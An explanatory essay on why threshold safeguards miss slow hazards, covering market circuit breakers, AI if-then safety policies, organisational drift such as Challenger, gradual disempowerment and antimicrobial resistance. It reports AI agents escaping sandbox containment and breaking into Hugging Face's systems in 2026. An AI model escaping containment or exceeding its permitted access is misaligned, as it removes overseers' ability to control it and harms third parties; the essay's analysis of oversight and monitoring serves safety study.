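# Slow hazards that threshold safeguards miss, and how to monitor a gradual loss of human influence over AI-run systems

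## Threshold safeguards, slow hazards and human influence: the basic ideas

A threshold safeguard is a protection that acts only when a measured quantity crosses a set line or a defined kind of event occurs. Fuses, smoke detectors and stock exchange trading halts work this way, as do many of the rules AI companies have written for their most capable models. A slow hazard is a danger that grows in steps too small to trip the safeguards in place. Safety scientists have described such dangers in organisations that drift past their own safety limits, and crisis researchers have described "creeping" crises, which give early signs over a long period but still get too little response. More recently, some AI researchers have argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in a similar way, as AI takes over one decision after another and no single step looks alarming.

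### How threshold safeguards work

The simplest threshold safeguard triggers an action when a chosen quantity crosses a fixed level. A well-known example is the circuit breaker in US stock markets, which halts trading automatically. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the rules, which compare the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its closing value on the previous day. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the markets for the rest of the day. The halts are meant only for very steep falls, which can exhaust liquidity, leaving sellers unable to find buyers. A notice in the Federal Register (2020) gives their purpose as promoting "stability and investor confidence during a period of significant stress". During a steep fall on 9 March 2020, the breakers halted trading across all US stock markets at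 once, as the legal publisher JD Supra noted.

A threshold set close to ordinary fluctuations causes needless stoppages, so designers face pressure to move it outwards, and each move widens the range of change that the safeguard ignores. In early 1998 the New York Stock Exchange still stopped trading for 30 minutes whenever the Dow Jones average fell 350 points. The Dow had climbed to around 9,000, so 350 points was a fall of less than 4%, and critics worried that halts came too soon and might themselves set off panic selling. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, approved new thresholds of roughly 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points. It wanted closures only in "a severe one-day decline of historic proportions", the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*.

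In an anomaly alarm, software predicts each new measurement from recent data and alerts someone when the actual value is too far from the prediction. A common version calculates the average and standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation around the average) of the last several weeks of data, and raises an alert when a new value is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the variation follows the usual bell curve, a perfectly steady process sets off such an alarm by chance about once in 370 measurements. The alarm needs no fixed limit in the original units, so nobody has to know beforehand which value is dangerous. It also keeps working as a business grows or the seasons change, because the software continually recalculates what counts as normal, which engineers call an adaptive baseline. However, any change that is slow enough becomes part of that baseline.

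If-then commitments apply the same logic to policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it for newcomers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or even development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, a model could guide a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer it to the public only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract that help. The developer may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers rely on easier stand-ins such as questions about biology, and a cautious developer puts the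 protections in place before the model reaches the capability threshold, to leave a buffer.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with published policies of this general type. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Models that reach a "Critical" threshold also require safeguards during development. This approach still has support. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their proposal would require safeguards before each step up in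 capability.

### Why they suit sudden failures

A threshold is easy to apply, because it only requires comparing a number with a limit. It is also clear, since every trader knows what 7% means, and hard to dispute, because the parties agreed on the response before the event. Karnofsky points to a further political advantage. People who expect a dangerous capability within months and people who expect it never can sign the same if-then commitment, since the second group thinks it will require little more of them than some testing.

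The exact placement of a threshold also matters less when a failure is sudden. A market that drops 12% in a morning crosses 6%, 7% and 8% in quick succession, so it hardly matters which of them the rule-makers picked. A sudden failure can also prompt action where nobody set a threshold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. An escape is an event with a date, so people can point to it in a meeting and ask what anyone is going to do about it.

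In practice, though, AI companies have found that thresholds are not always clear. Anthropic published the first if-then policy and originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Two and a half years later, in the post introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) called pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial meant to resolve the question took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Two weeks before that post, Anthropic (2026) had similarly acknowledged in its log of policy updates that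 ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by August 2026, after one of its models neared the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A threshold is hard to dispute when everyone measures the quantity in the same way, as with a stock index. It becomes much easier to dispute when experts must estimate the quantity and it approaches the threshold slowly, leaving a long period in which they can't be sure whether it has crossed.

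### How a slow hazard gets past

A price that starts at 100 and falls by 1% every trading day will be at 100 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 54.7, after 60 days. The owner will have lost about 45% of the money, even though each day's fall was far below a 7% daily limit.

The limit fails to catch this because its reference point moves. The exchanges recalculate the trigger levels every day from the previous close, according to an SEC investor bulletin. In the example, the price that would halt trading falls from 93 on the first day to about 51.4 on the sixtieth. If the exchanges had kept measuring from the original 100, they would have recorded a total fall of more than 7% on day 8 and more than 20% on day 23.

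A circuit breaker is meant to deal with a market that has run out of buyers. A market falling 1% a day may have plenty of buyers, so the breaker isn't defective for failing to respond. The slow fall is a hazard for others, such as a pension fund that must keep its assets above what it owes. The fund is affected by the total loss, which the breaker doesn't measure because it tracks only the latest step. A slow hazard is therefore slow relative to particular safeguards. For example, a decline that never trips a daily limit would trip a limit on the loss since January.

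A slow hazard can end with or without a sudden catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control over AI as an accumulation of less severe disruptions that weakens a system's resilience until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. The situation can also keep getting worse without a critical event, past the point where anyone can easily fix it.

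Karnofsky wrote that if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents, and that such risks may be best handled "by noticing and reacting to risky dynamics". This is sensible advice, but somebody still has to decide which dynamics to watch, what would count as noticing, and when to react.

### Human influence and its gradual loss

An AI-run system is an organisation or process in which AI makes or prepares most of the decisions. Even if a person signs every letter, the system still counts as AI-run if that person usually signs whatever the AI drafted.

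Human influence is people's ability to change what a system does, which takes skill and practical means as well as the right to intervene. A manager who may overrule the software at any time has little influence if the staff can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The same can be true of whole societies. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared, if people had also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring that influence.

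*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a related but more detailed concept, control, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and component parts whose goals do not conflict. Control therefore comes in degrees, and a group can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A group can also lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and no AI has to gain the control that people lose.

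Chin and colleagues' concept of control is not quite the same as human influence. If a machine served someone faithfully but they could not redirect it, they might still get everything they wanted. By Chin and colleagues' definition, they might then remain in control of what they care about, even with almost no influence over the machine. This matters for monitoring because users' satisfaction is poor evidence that anyone could still change the system if they became dissatisfied.

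Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step, without any sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes an end point where humanity is "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In its scenario, competitive pressure to replace people is enough to cause this, without a leap in AI capability or a conspiracy among AI systems. The paper argues that replacing people would also remove the main reason institutions serve them. The hypothesis is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. If the hypothesis is right, detecting the loss of influence is a serious problem. *AI Researchers Must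 Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control would decrease subtly, and that people might not notice before they had ceded their authority.

### An invented example: the benefits office

Civilisations are hard to reason about with numbers, so we use a small example in which every quantity is known. The office described below and all its figures are invented.

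A public office decides claims for benefits. An AI system drafts each decision, and human officers review the drafts and change those they think are wrong. The share they change, called the override rate, is 12% in week 0. The weekly figure varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, because claims are harder in some weeks than in others. The underlying rate falls by 0.05 percentage points a week as the officers get out of practice at finding mistakes.

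If the override rate falls below 8%, too many wrong decisions get through. At 0.05 percentage points a week, the rate takes 80 weeks to fall from 12% to 8%. Nobody in the office knows that this threshold exists. A falling override rate also isn't necessarily a bad sign, since it would fall if the AI's drafts were getting better.

Restoring the officers' practice takes 40 weeks, so a programme must start by week 40 to finish by week 80, when the harm it is meant to prevent would occur.

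| Week | Underlying override rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | The decline begins |
| 40 | 10% | Last moment to decide on restoring the officers' practice |
| 80 | 8% | Too many wrong decisions start to get through |

In any one week the decline is a twentieth of the standard deviation, too small to notice. Over a 13-week quarter it adds up to 0.65 points, which is still less than one standard deviation. By week 40 the underlying rate has dropped by two standard deviations, and a typical weekly report shows 10%. But an office whose rate had stayed at 12% would also report 10% or less about one week in 44, so a manager who had watched such an office for 40 weeks would probably have seen such a figure already.

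## How organisations move past their own safety limits

The officers in the benefits office gradually lose practice at finding mistakes because most drafts are right, checking them is dull and more claims are waiting. Nobody decides that they should get worse at it. Safety scientists call this "drift into failure", in which an organisation moves towards and past its safety limits through small adaptations that make sense to the people who make them.

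In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner argued that disasters have an incubation period in which latent errors accumulate without visible effect. Each step is usually too small for anyone to notice, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online overview of this research. Warning signs do appear during this period, but people overlook them because of shared beliefs about what the hazards are and how to avoid them, according to the summary of Turner's argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026).

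### Pressure towards a boundary nobody can see

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explained why small changes tend to accumulate in one direction, when in principle they could make work either safer or more dangerous. Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured an organisation's work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if the point crosses the first, the staff can't cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

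People have some freedom in how they do their jobs and keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers encourage the variations that save money, and workers keep the ones that save effort. These pressures push work away from economic failure and overload, and therefore, on average, towards the boundary where accidents happen.

Managers see costs in the accounts every month and workers feel their workload every day, but people often learn where the safety boundary was only after someone has crossed it. Organisations therefore work to a perceived boundary, set some way short of where they believe accidents begin. The margin between the two costs money, and it looks more wasteful the longer nothing goes wrong. Brooker's *The Operations Gradient*, an engineer's commentary on Rasmussen's model, quotes a lecture in which the anaesthesia researcher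 Richard Cook said that repeated success "leads us to believe that the margin is too conservative".

Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. Safety campaigns move work back from the boundary, but only while they continue, because costs and workload exert constant pressure. Wider margins may not last either, since people adapt to them. For example, drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Brooker is sceptical of this second claim, with some reason. Road safety has improved a great deal since researchers first made it, and skiers do not seem to take noticeably more risks when they wear helmets. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to find the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them practise coping near it. In the benefits office, somebody would first have to discover the 8% limit.

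### Why extra layers of defence can hide the movement

Engineers protect hazardous systems with several independent defences, so that no single failure causes an accident. Rasmussen argued that when people neglect one defence, the others still work and nothing visible happens, so nobody learns that the neglect was dangerous. Under steady pressure to save money, the defences are therefore likely to decay one after another.

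Suppose a shipping company makes 100 risky departures a year and has three independent defences, each of which fails on average once in 100 departures. All three will fail together about once in 10,000 years. If the crews stop using one of them, the company can expect an accident about once a century. If they stop using a second, it can expect one about every year. The first lapse makes an accident 100 times as likely, but a manager who watches only the accident record would have almost no chance of noticing it.

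The layers also make it harder for people to judge their own shortcuts, because the danger of skipping one check depends on whether others are still doing theirs. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He found that the ship's design, the berths at two harbours, cargo and passenger loading, traffic scheduling and the crew's working patterns all contributed. People in separate departments had each tried to run their own part cheaply, and none of them could see the state of all the defences. Rasmussen concluded that preventing the final mistake would probably only have postponed such an accident, because another ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour would have set it off later.

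The last stage can be fast. *Going solid*, by Cook and Rasmussen, applies the model to hospitals, where activities in one department once had little effect on the others. This slack let the system absorb short surges in demand. When an organisation uses up such slack, a small disturbance can spread quickly and move the organisation much closer to the boundary in one jump. An anomaly alarm might detect the jump, but there may be little time left to respond.

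### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rasmussen's model describes the forces acting on an organisation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a group of competent people can see a warning sign and stop treating it as one. Her case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The cause was the failure of O-rings, the seals in the joints of its solid rocket boosters.

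NASA's original design standard allowed no joint failures. Engineers then found that hot gas was eroding the seals in flight. They openly recorded and tracked the damage, which occurred on 14 of the 24 flights before the accident, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*. But the shuttle came home each time, and people began to feel that the damage was not dangerous. Managers approved formal waivers so that flights could continue despite the breach of the design goal. According to the same overview, people at NASA eventually stopped thinking of the damage as a deviation, although it far exceeded what their own basic rules allowed. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal because nothing bad has followed.

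The burden of proof also moved, as Barkett and colleagues recount. At first, engineers had to show that a flight was safe. After years of successful flights and several launch delays, anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. On the evening before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching because the forecast was below freezing and they feared the seals would fail. They had to prove the launch was unsafe, and managers overruled them.

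The earlier flights were weak evidence that the shuttle could fly safely with damaged seals. If a damaged seal had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle, fourteen flights in a row with damaged seals would still all return safely about 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴). So the record that reassured NASA was compatible with a risk that nobody there would have knowingly accepted. The record also covered only particular conditions, and the morning of the launch was unusually cold.

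Vaughan argues that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, and that their organisation had given them reasons to believe it. This differs from the usual explanation after an accident, that managers weighed the risk against the schedule and decided to gamble. If she is right, punishing managers for gambling will not prevent the next case. NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book came out, when foam from the fuel tank damaged the heat protection. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, contrary to the design, and staff had come to treat it as a maintenance issue.

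### Drift without deadlines, and the part that safety bodies play

Organisations can move past their own safety limits without commercial pressure. In 1994, two US Air Force fighter pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, a former military engineer who analysed the case, attributed it partly to "practical drift", which he defined as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in ISHN's *practical drift and writing safety rules*). According to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, Snook's explanation is that local units adapt central rules to suit their own circumstances. Each adaptation can work well for years inside the unit that made it, but becomes dangerous when units have to work together and each expects the others to follow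 the written rules.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker combined these ideas in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He attributed drift to scarcity and competition, change in small steps, technology whose behaviour people do not fully understand, and safety bodies that contribute to the drift themselves. In 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific after a part of its tail trim system broke, in what looked like a maintenance failure. Dekker argued that maintenance committees, working groups and the regulator, all of which existed to keep the aircraft safe, had contributed to the crash through a series of decisions and approvals. When a safety body approves a small change, the change seems safe because it appears to have been examined, and it becomes a precedent for the next one.

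Adding a committee may not solve the problem. If reviewers compare each proposal with the previous approval, they can miss a large change made in small steps. A daily limit on stock market falls has the same weakness, because a series of smaller falls can add up to a large one without triggering it.

### What simulations add

Researchers have also built computer models of Rasmussen's picture to see whether the forces he described would be enough to produce drift. J. Bradley Morrison and Robert Wears published one such model in *Cognition, Technology and Work*. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes its set-up. A single vertical scale measures how safely an organisation is working. Pressure for efficiency pushes the organisation down the scale, and safety pressure pushes it up when it comes close to the perceived boundary,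 which lies above the true one.

Two feedback loops produce the drift. When work dips below the perceived boundary and no accident follows, people conclude that the lower position is acceptable and move the perceived boundary down. Safety pressure then weakens because the organisation seems further from danger. Meanwhile, managers come to expect the savings, which strengthens the pressure for efficiency. Each loop reinforces itself, so the organisation can keep drifting even if nobody becomes greedier or more careless.

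Nizar and colleagues extended the model to shipping companies, where managers on shore may not know about the shortcuts that tired crews take at sea. They ran 100 simulations in which the managers saw only some of the risky behaviour, and 100 in which they saw all of it. Over 15 simulated years, the poorly informed companies had an average of 13.1 accidents and the well-informed ones had 7.8, about 40% fewer. Better information slowed the drift but did not stop it, and the well-informed companies still had roughly one accident every two years.

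These figures should not guide any real company, because the model's values are assumptions, its scales have no real units, and it uses no accident data. The model shows only that a few plausible rules of behaviour are enough to produce drift, without anyone intending harm and without any sudden change.

A second simulation, in *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, adds the regulator. Perceived risk follows the frequency of common failures, while the likelihood of a disaster follows the gap between ideal safety and the way people actually work. In the early years of an aircraft or a chemical plant, engineers learn from frequent small failures and fix them. Perceived risk falls, the regulator trusts the operator more, and together they cut back the spare capacity that would prevent a disaster. The operator also gives up some safety for productivity. If L is the likelihood of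 a disaster and C is the capacity to prevent one, the model calculates the disaster's size from max(0, L − C). This is zero as long as C is larger, however fast the gap between them is closing. The everyday failure record can therefore keep improving while the system moves closer to disaster, and the improvement can even help cause the disaster.

In this model, a disaster makes the industry re-examine its practices and restore safety. Whistleblowers can have the same effect without a disaster if their reports cause enough public alarm.

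### Is drift only visible in hindsight?

A list of broken rules is very weak evidence of drift. Dekker himself cautioned that investigators who search the history of an accident will nearly always find departures from procedure that they can string together into a drift, though periods of safe operation may contain just as many. Rasmussen similarly observed that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike simply by working to rule.

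Defenders of the idea of drift reply that it involves more than broken rules. *Rasmussen and practical drift* points out that it also includes changes in how people perceive risk, what they prioritise and how they deal with other organisations. This is true, but hindsight remains a problem, because an investigator who knows the outcome can read a change in attitudes into old memos at least as easily as a breach of procedure. The reply works only where someone recorded the attitudes at the time, as NASA did with its waivers.

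*Challenger*, the Black Hawks and Zeebrugge are also a biased sample, because they are famous for ending badly. Even if nine in ten organisations that had disasters had drifted beforehand, this would tell us little about whether drift leads to disaster unless far fewer of the safe ones had drifted too. Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, aviation and healthcare. The review is good evidence that the process is widespread, but not of how often it ends in disaster. If anything, a very common process is a poor predictor of a rare event. Barkett and colleagues accept this limit for their own cases, which they say show how the process works, not how often it leads to failure.

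Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, went further and argued that drift is normally "a drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Workers who depart from a bad procedure often make the job safer, and an organisation that forbade all such departures would lose what its staff had learned. This is compatible with Rasmussen's model, which predicts only the average direction of change where pressure to save money and effort is strong and nobody can see the safety boundary. Hollnagel is probably right where workers quickly see the consequences of their own shortcuts.

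Together, the objections make the mechanism less useful as a diagnosis, though they don't refute it. It would be unwise to conclude that an organisation is drifting just because it has changed its rules several times and has not yet had an accident, since nearly every organisation fits that description.

### Telling drift from ordinary adaptation

A steady trend suggests that a change is more than random variation, but the change may be an improvement. The benefits office's override rate, for example, might be falling only because the AI's drafts are getting better. To find out, somebody has to measure the safety margin itself, perhaps by checking how many of the wrong drafts the officers still catch.

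Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, warns that standard anomaly detection can flag a safe trade-off as a build-up of risk when the data are shares of a whole. Suppose one software team cuts the share of its time spent on new features from 50% to 45%, and another cuts the share spent on safety checks from 6% to 1%. An alarm based only on the size of the fall would respond the same way to both, because each share fell by five points, even though the first team cut a tenth of its feature work and the second cut five sixths of its safety checks.

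The reasons people accepted a change also help distinguish learning from normalization. Learning normally rests on evidence that could have come out the other way, such as the result of a test under the worst expected conditions, while normalization rests mainly on the fact that nothing has happened yet. Another check is whether the organisation ever tightens a rule in response to bad news short of an accident. If every revision over ten years loosened something, it is hard to believe that the changes came from learning.

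Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on timing. They expect an organisation that is learning to change its rules when new safety information arrives, and one that is normalising deviance to change them when competitors act. The test is useful because anyone can date both kinds of event from public records, without guessing what managers were thinking.

### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett and colleagues apply the whole framework to the companies that build the most capable AI models. They argue that four mechanisms preceded the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and that AI developers now show all four at once. They also argue that a company could complete every safety procedure it has and still drift, because the drift happens inside the procedures. The quality of the evidence varies considerably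 across the four mechanisms.

Production pressure is the easiest to believe. A handful of companies compete for customers and prestige, and governments in the United States and China have described AI as a matter of national security. It is harder to show that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution now have to justify it. Three of the four works the paper cites as support were published in 2018 or earlier, including a theoretical model of an AI race and a book about superintelligence. They predicted such a reversal when the companies in question were barely selling AI models or did not yet exist, so they can't show that it has happened there.

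The paper's second mechanism is false assurance from prior success. Developers treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment could fail. It does not show that OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs and got used to them, which an analogy with the O-rings would require. OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 does not settle whether they had, because organisations that drift often react strongly to a conspicuous event, as NASA did after *Challenger*.

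Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way hierarchy and the division of labour keep safety information from the people who could act on it, even when nobody is concealing anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had come to handle small anomalies informally and often did not report them. In AI companies, safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives. The evidence is mainly testimony from researchers who resigned, including Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, several of whom described standards eroding as one release after another passed without visible harm. These first-hand accounts are the most direct evidence in the paper, but they come from people who disagreed strongly enough to leave, so a fair test would also need accounts from those who stayed.

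The fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, has the clearest factual basis but is the hardest to call drift. AI developers largely write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide what follows from the results. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA had independence to lose, whereas the paper describes oversight of AI as still embryonic. Weak oversight is a serious problem, but oversight of AI has not eroded, because it was never strong.

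Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence, because the full record of such a process exists only after the failure. The resignations and rewritten safety policies could reflect normalization, but they could also reflect companies learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is a warning sign at all. AI companies also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay the same. They also acknowledge that they treat companies and states as if they worked alike.

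Their proposed next step is to collect every version of the companies' safety policies, code each revision as looser or stricter, and compare the dates with safety incidents and competitors' moves. This would be worth doing, but the results would be hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a competitor's new model is often both a commercial threat and new information about what AI can do, so a revision that follows it could be a response to either. Second, a looser rule is not always worse. A company that finds a threshold too vague to apply, as Anthropic said of its own capability levels, may have learned something real or may have found a respectable reason to relax the rule, and the new wording could be the same in both cases. Coders would need to see the evidence each company had when it made the change, and much of that is not public.

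## Why slow threats go unnoticed or unanswered

People in a drifting organisation mostly do not know that anything is wrong. But experts have publicly warned about many slow threats to whole societies for years, and governments have still done little. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call this kind of threat a creeping crisis. One of their examples is AIDS in the United States. Many people had already died of it by 1985, but by their account the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only when the film star Rock Hudson died of it that year. His death made new people pay attention to the disease, although it added nothing to what doctors knew about it.

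### What counts as a creeping crisis

Many crisis researchers define a crisis as a situation in which people in authority see a threat to core values or vital systems and believe they must act at once, despite deep uncertainty. Disaster researchers more often treat a crisis as an objective fact, so a flood is a crisis regardless of how anyone perceives it. Boin and colleagues combine the two approaches, so their definition covers both the threat and people's response to it.

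In this section, a slow threat is one that endangers widely shared values or the systems that keep people alive. It develops over time and across places, often with bursts, pauses and reversals, and may begin far from where it eventually does the most harm. Smaller incidents with the same underlying cause, called precursor events, give early signs of it. Political and public attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it.

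Under the last condition, a slow threat stops counting as a creeping crisis once a government deals with it adequately, so creeping crises get too little response by definition. To learn why governments neglect some slow threats, researchers would have to compare them with slow threats that governments handled well. One candidate is the damage to the ozone layer, since countries agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals responsible.

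### Why attention falls behind

The attention a threat receives can change independently of the damage it could do. The public may worry while politicians dismiss the problem, and a symbolic measure may calm people without affecting the threat. Politicians and journalists can follow only a limited number of problems at once, and they tire of long ones. Boin and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that public concern, policymakers' ideas and politicians' priorities usually develop separately until a "focusing event" brings them together. A slow threat may not produce such an event until it has done serious harm.

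Precursor events give less warning than they should because officials can usually manage each one. A hospital contains an outbreak or a fire brigade puts out a forest fire, people relax, and the underlying cause continues to grow. An office that closes each incident report when the incident ends has the same problem unless somebody also counts the reports.

Even shocking incidents may not prompt a response to a slow threat. Dutch experts had warned for years about organised crime, and gangs had beheaded a victim and killed bystanders, yet politicians did not make it a priority. They called for a broad response in September 2019, the day after Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a crown witness against a gang leader, was murdered. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted which killing would have this effect.

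Politicians also have reasons to ignore a threat they can see. Whoever takes charge of it may be blamed for years of neglect, and may reasonably expect it to erupt only after they leave office. Voters often depend on the cause of the threat, such as cheap antibiotics or cars. Waiting can also be sensible. Boin and colleagues point out that many problems go away by themselves, and that a government can quickly lose public trust if it takes drastic measures while the danger is still uncertain.

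Gradual hazards give more warning than sudden ones, which in theory should make them easier to manage, as *Progress, traditions and future directions in research on disasters involving slow-onset hazards* notes. But the extra time helps only if people agree that there is a hazard, and a slow one is easier to dispute. *Challenges associated with creeping disasters in disaster risk science and practice* gives the example of famine, where groups who still have food may organise to deny that one is developing.

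### Why nobody takes charge

Most public bodies now have people who manage risks and people who manage crises. Boin and Lodge (2019) argue in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management* that creeping crises fall between the two groups' responsibilities. Risk managers work on defined dangers whose likelihood and consequences they can estimate, and they are seldom in a hurry. Crisis managers take over when something has happened, nobody is sure what is going on and decisions can't wait.

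A creeping crisis is as uncertain as a crisis but no more urgent than an ordinary risk. Risk managers cannot define it precisely enough to assess it. Crisis managers do not take it on because it has not reached the level at which they respond, and a crisis team that follows this rule is itself a threshold safeguard.

Boin and Lodge want a new type of organisation, with its own resources, to monitor these threats and decide when one has become a crisis. They concede that even a single organisation finds it hard to sustain attention, and that there is always a temptation to hand a threat back to the risk managers. Their proposal would at least make one organisation responsible for both tasks, but unless it could also start a response, it might produce little more than further warnings.

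### Antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria, fungi and other microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Each use of an antibiotic favours the bacteria that survive it. A single unnecessary prescription adds very little resistance, and most of the harm falls on other people later.

The World Health Organization (WHO) collects data on antibiotic resistance from more than 100 countries. CIDRAP's *WHO: Antimicrobial resistance is widespread globally and increasing* reports that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 resisted antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO tracks, by an average of 5% to 15% a year. At 10% a year, resistance would double in a little over seven years.

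In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimated how many people die because bacteria resist drugs. Their narrower measure counts deaths that would not have occurred if ordinary drugs had worked against the infection. These deaths rose from 1.06 million in 1990 to 1.20 million in 2019, then fell to 1.14 million in 2021. They forecast 1.91 million a year by 2050. Total deaths by 2050 could reach 39 million, according to a WHO assessment that Shetty (2026) reported in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*.

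Their broader measure counts all deaths that would not have occurred without the resistant infection. It rose by only about 3% between 1990 and 2019, from 4.77 million to 4.94 million a year. Naghavi and colleagues divided this small change into its causes, two of which involve sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| What changed between 1990 and 2019 | Effect on yearly deaths |
|---|---|
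| The world's population grew | +1,740,000 |
| The population became older | +792,000 |
| The death rate from sepsis fell | −3,090,000 |
| The types of infection studied caused a smaller share of sepsis deaths | −181,000 |
| The bacteria studied caused a larger share of those deaths | +227,000 |
| More of those deaths involved resistant bacteria | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

Someone who watched only the total would have seen almost no change, and the death rate fell by 29%, from 89.6 to 63.8 per 100,000 people. Yet the growth of resistance would by itself have added 675,000 deaths a year. These figures illustrate Boin and Lodge's warning that apparent improvements can conceal a deepening threat. But the improvement was also real. Far fewer people were dying of infections, and a monitor that reported only the rise in resistance would also have been misleading.

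A global total can also hide opposite trends in different groups. Between 1990 and 2021, annual deaths on the narrower measure fell from 488,000 to 193,000 among children under five but rose by almost 90% among people aged 70 and over.

### Unseen threats and unanswered ones

In some countries, nobody knows how far resistance has spread. In 2023, 48% of countries sent no data to WHO's surveillance system, and about half of those that did lacked the means to produce reliable figures, according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*. Only about a quarter of countries, then, supplied reliable data. These gaps could also make resistance seem more common than it is. CIDRAP's report explains that poorer countries may test few patients and send results only from hospitals that treat the most severe infections.

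Limited laboratory capacity is part of the difficulty. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that only 36% of countries have a national reference laboratory equipped to test for antimicrobial resistance in both the bacteria and the fungi that WHO selected. The global target is 80% by 2030. Fewer countries can test for the selected fungi (39%) than for the bacteria (72%), according to Shetty's figures.

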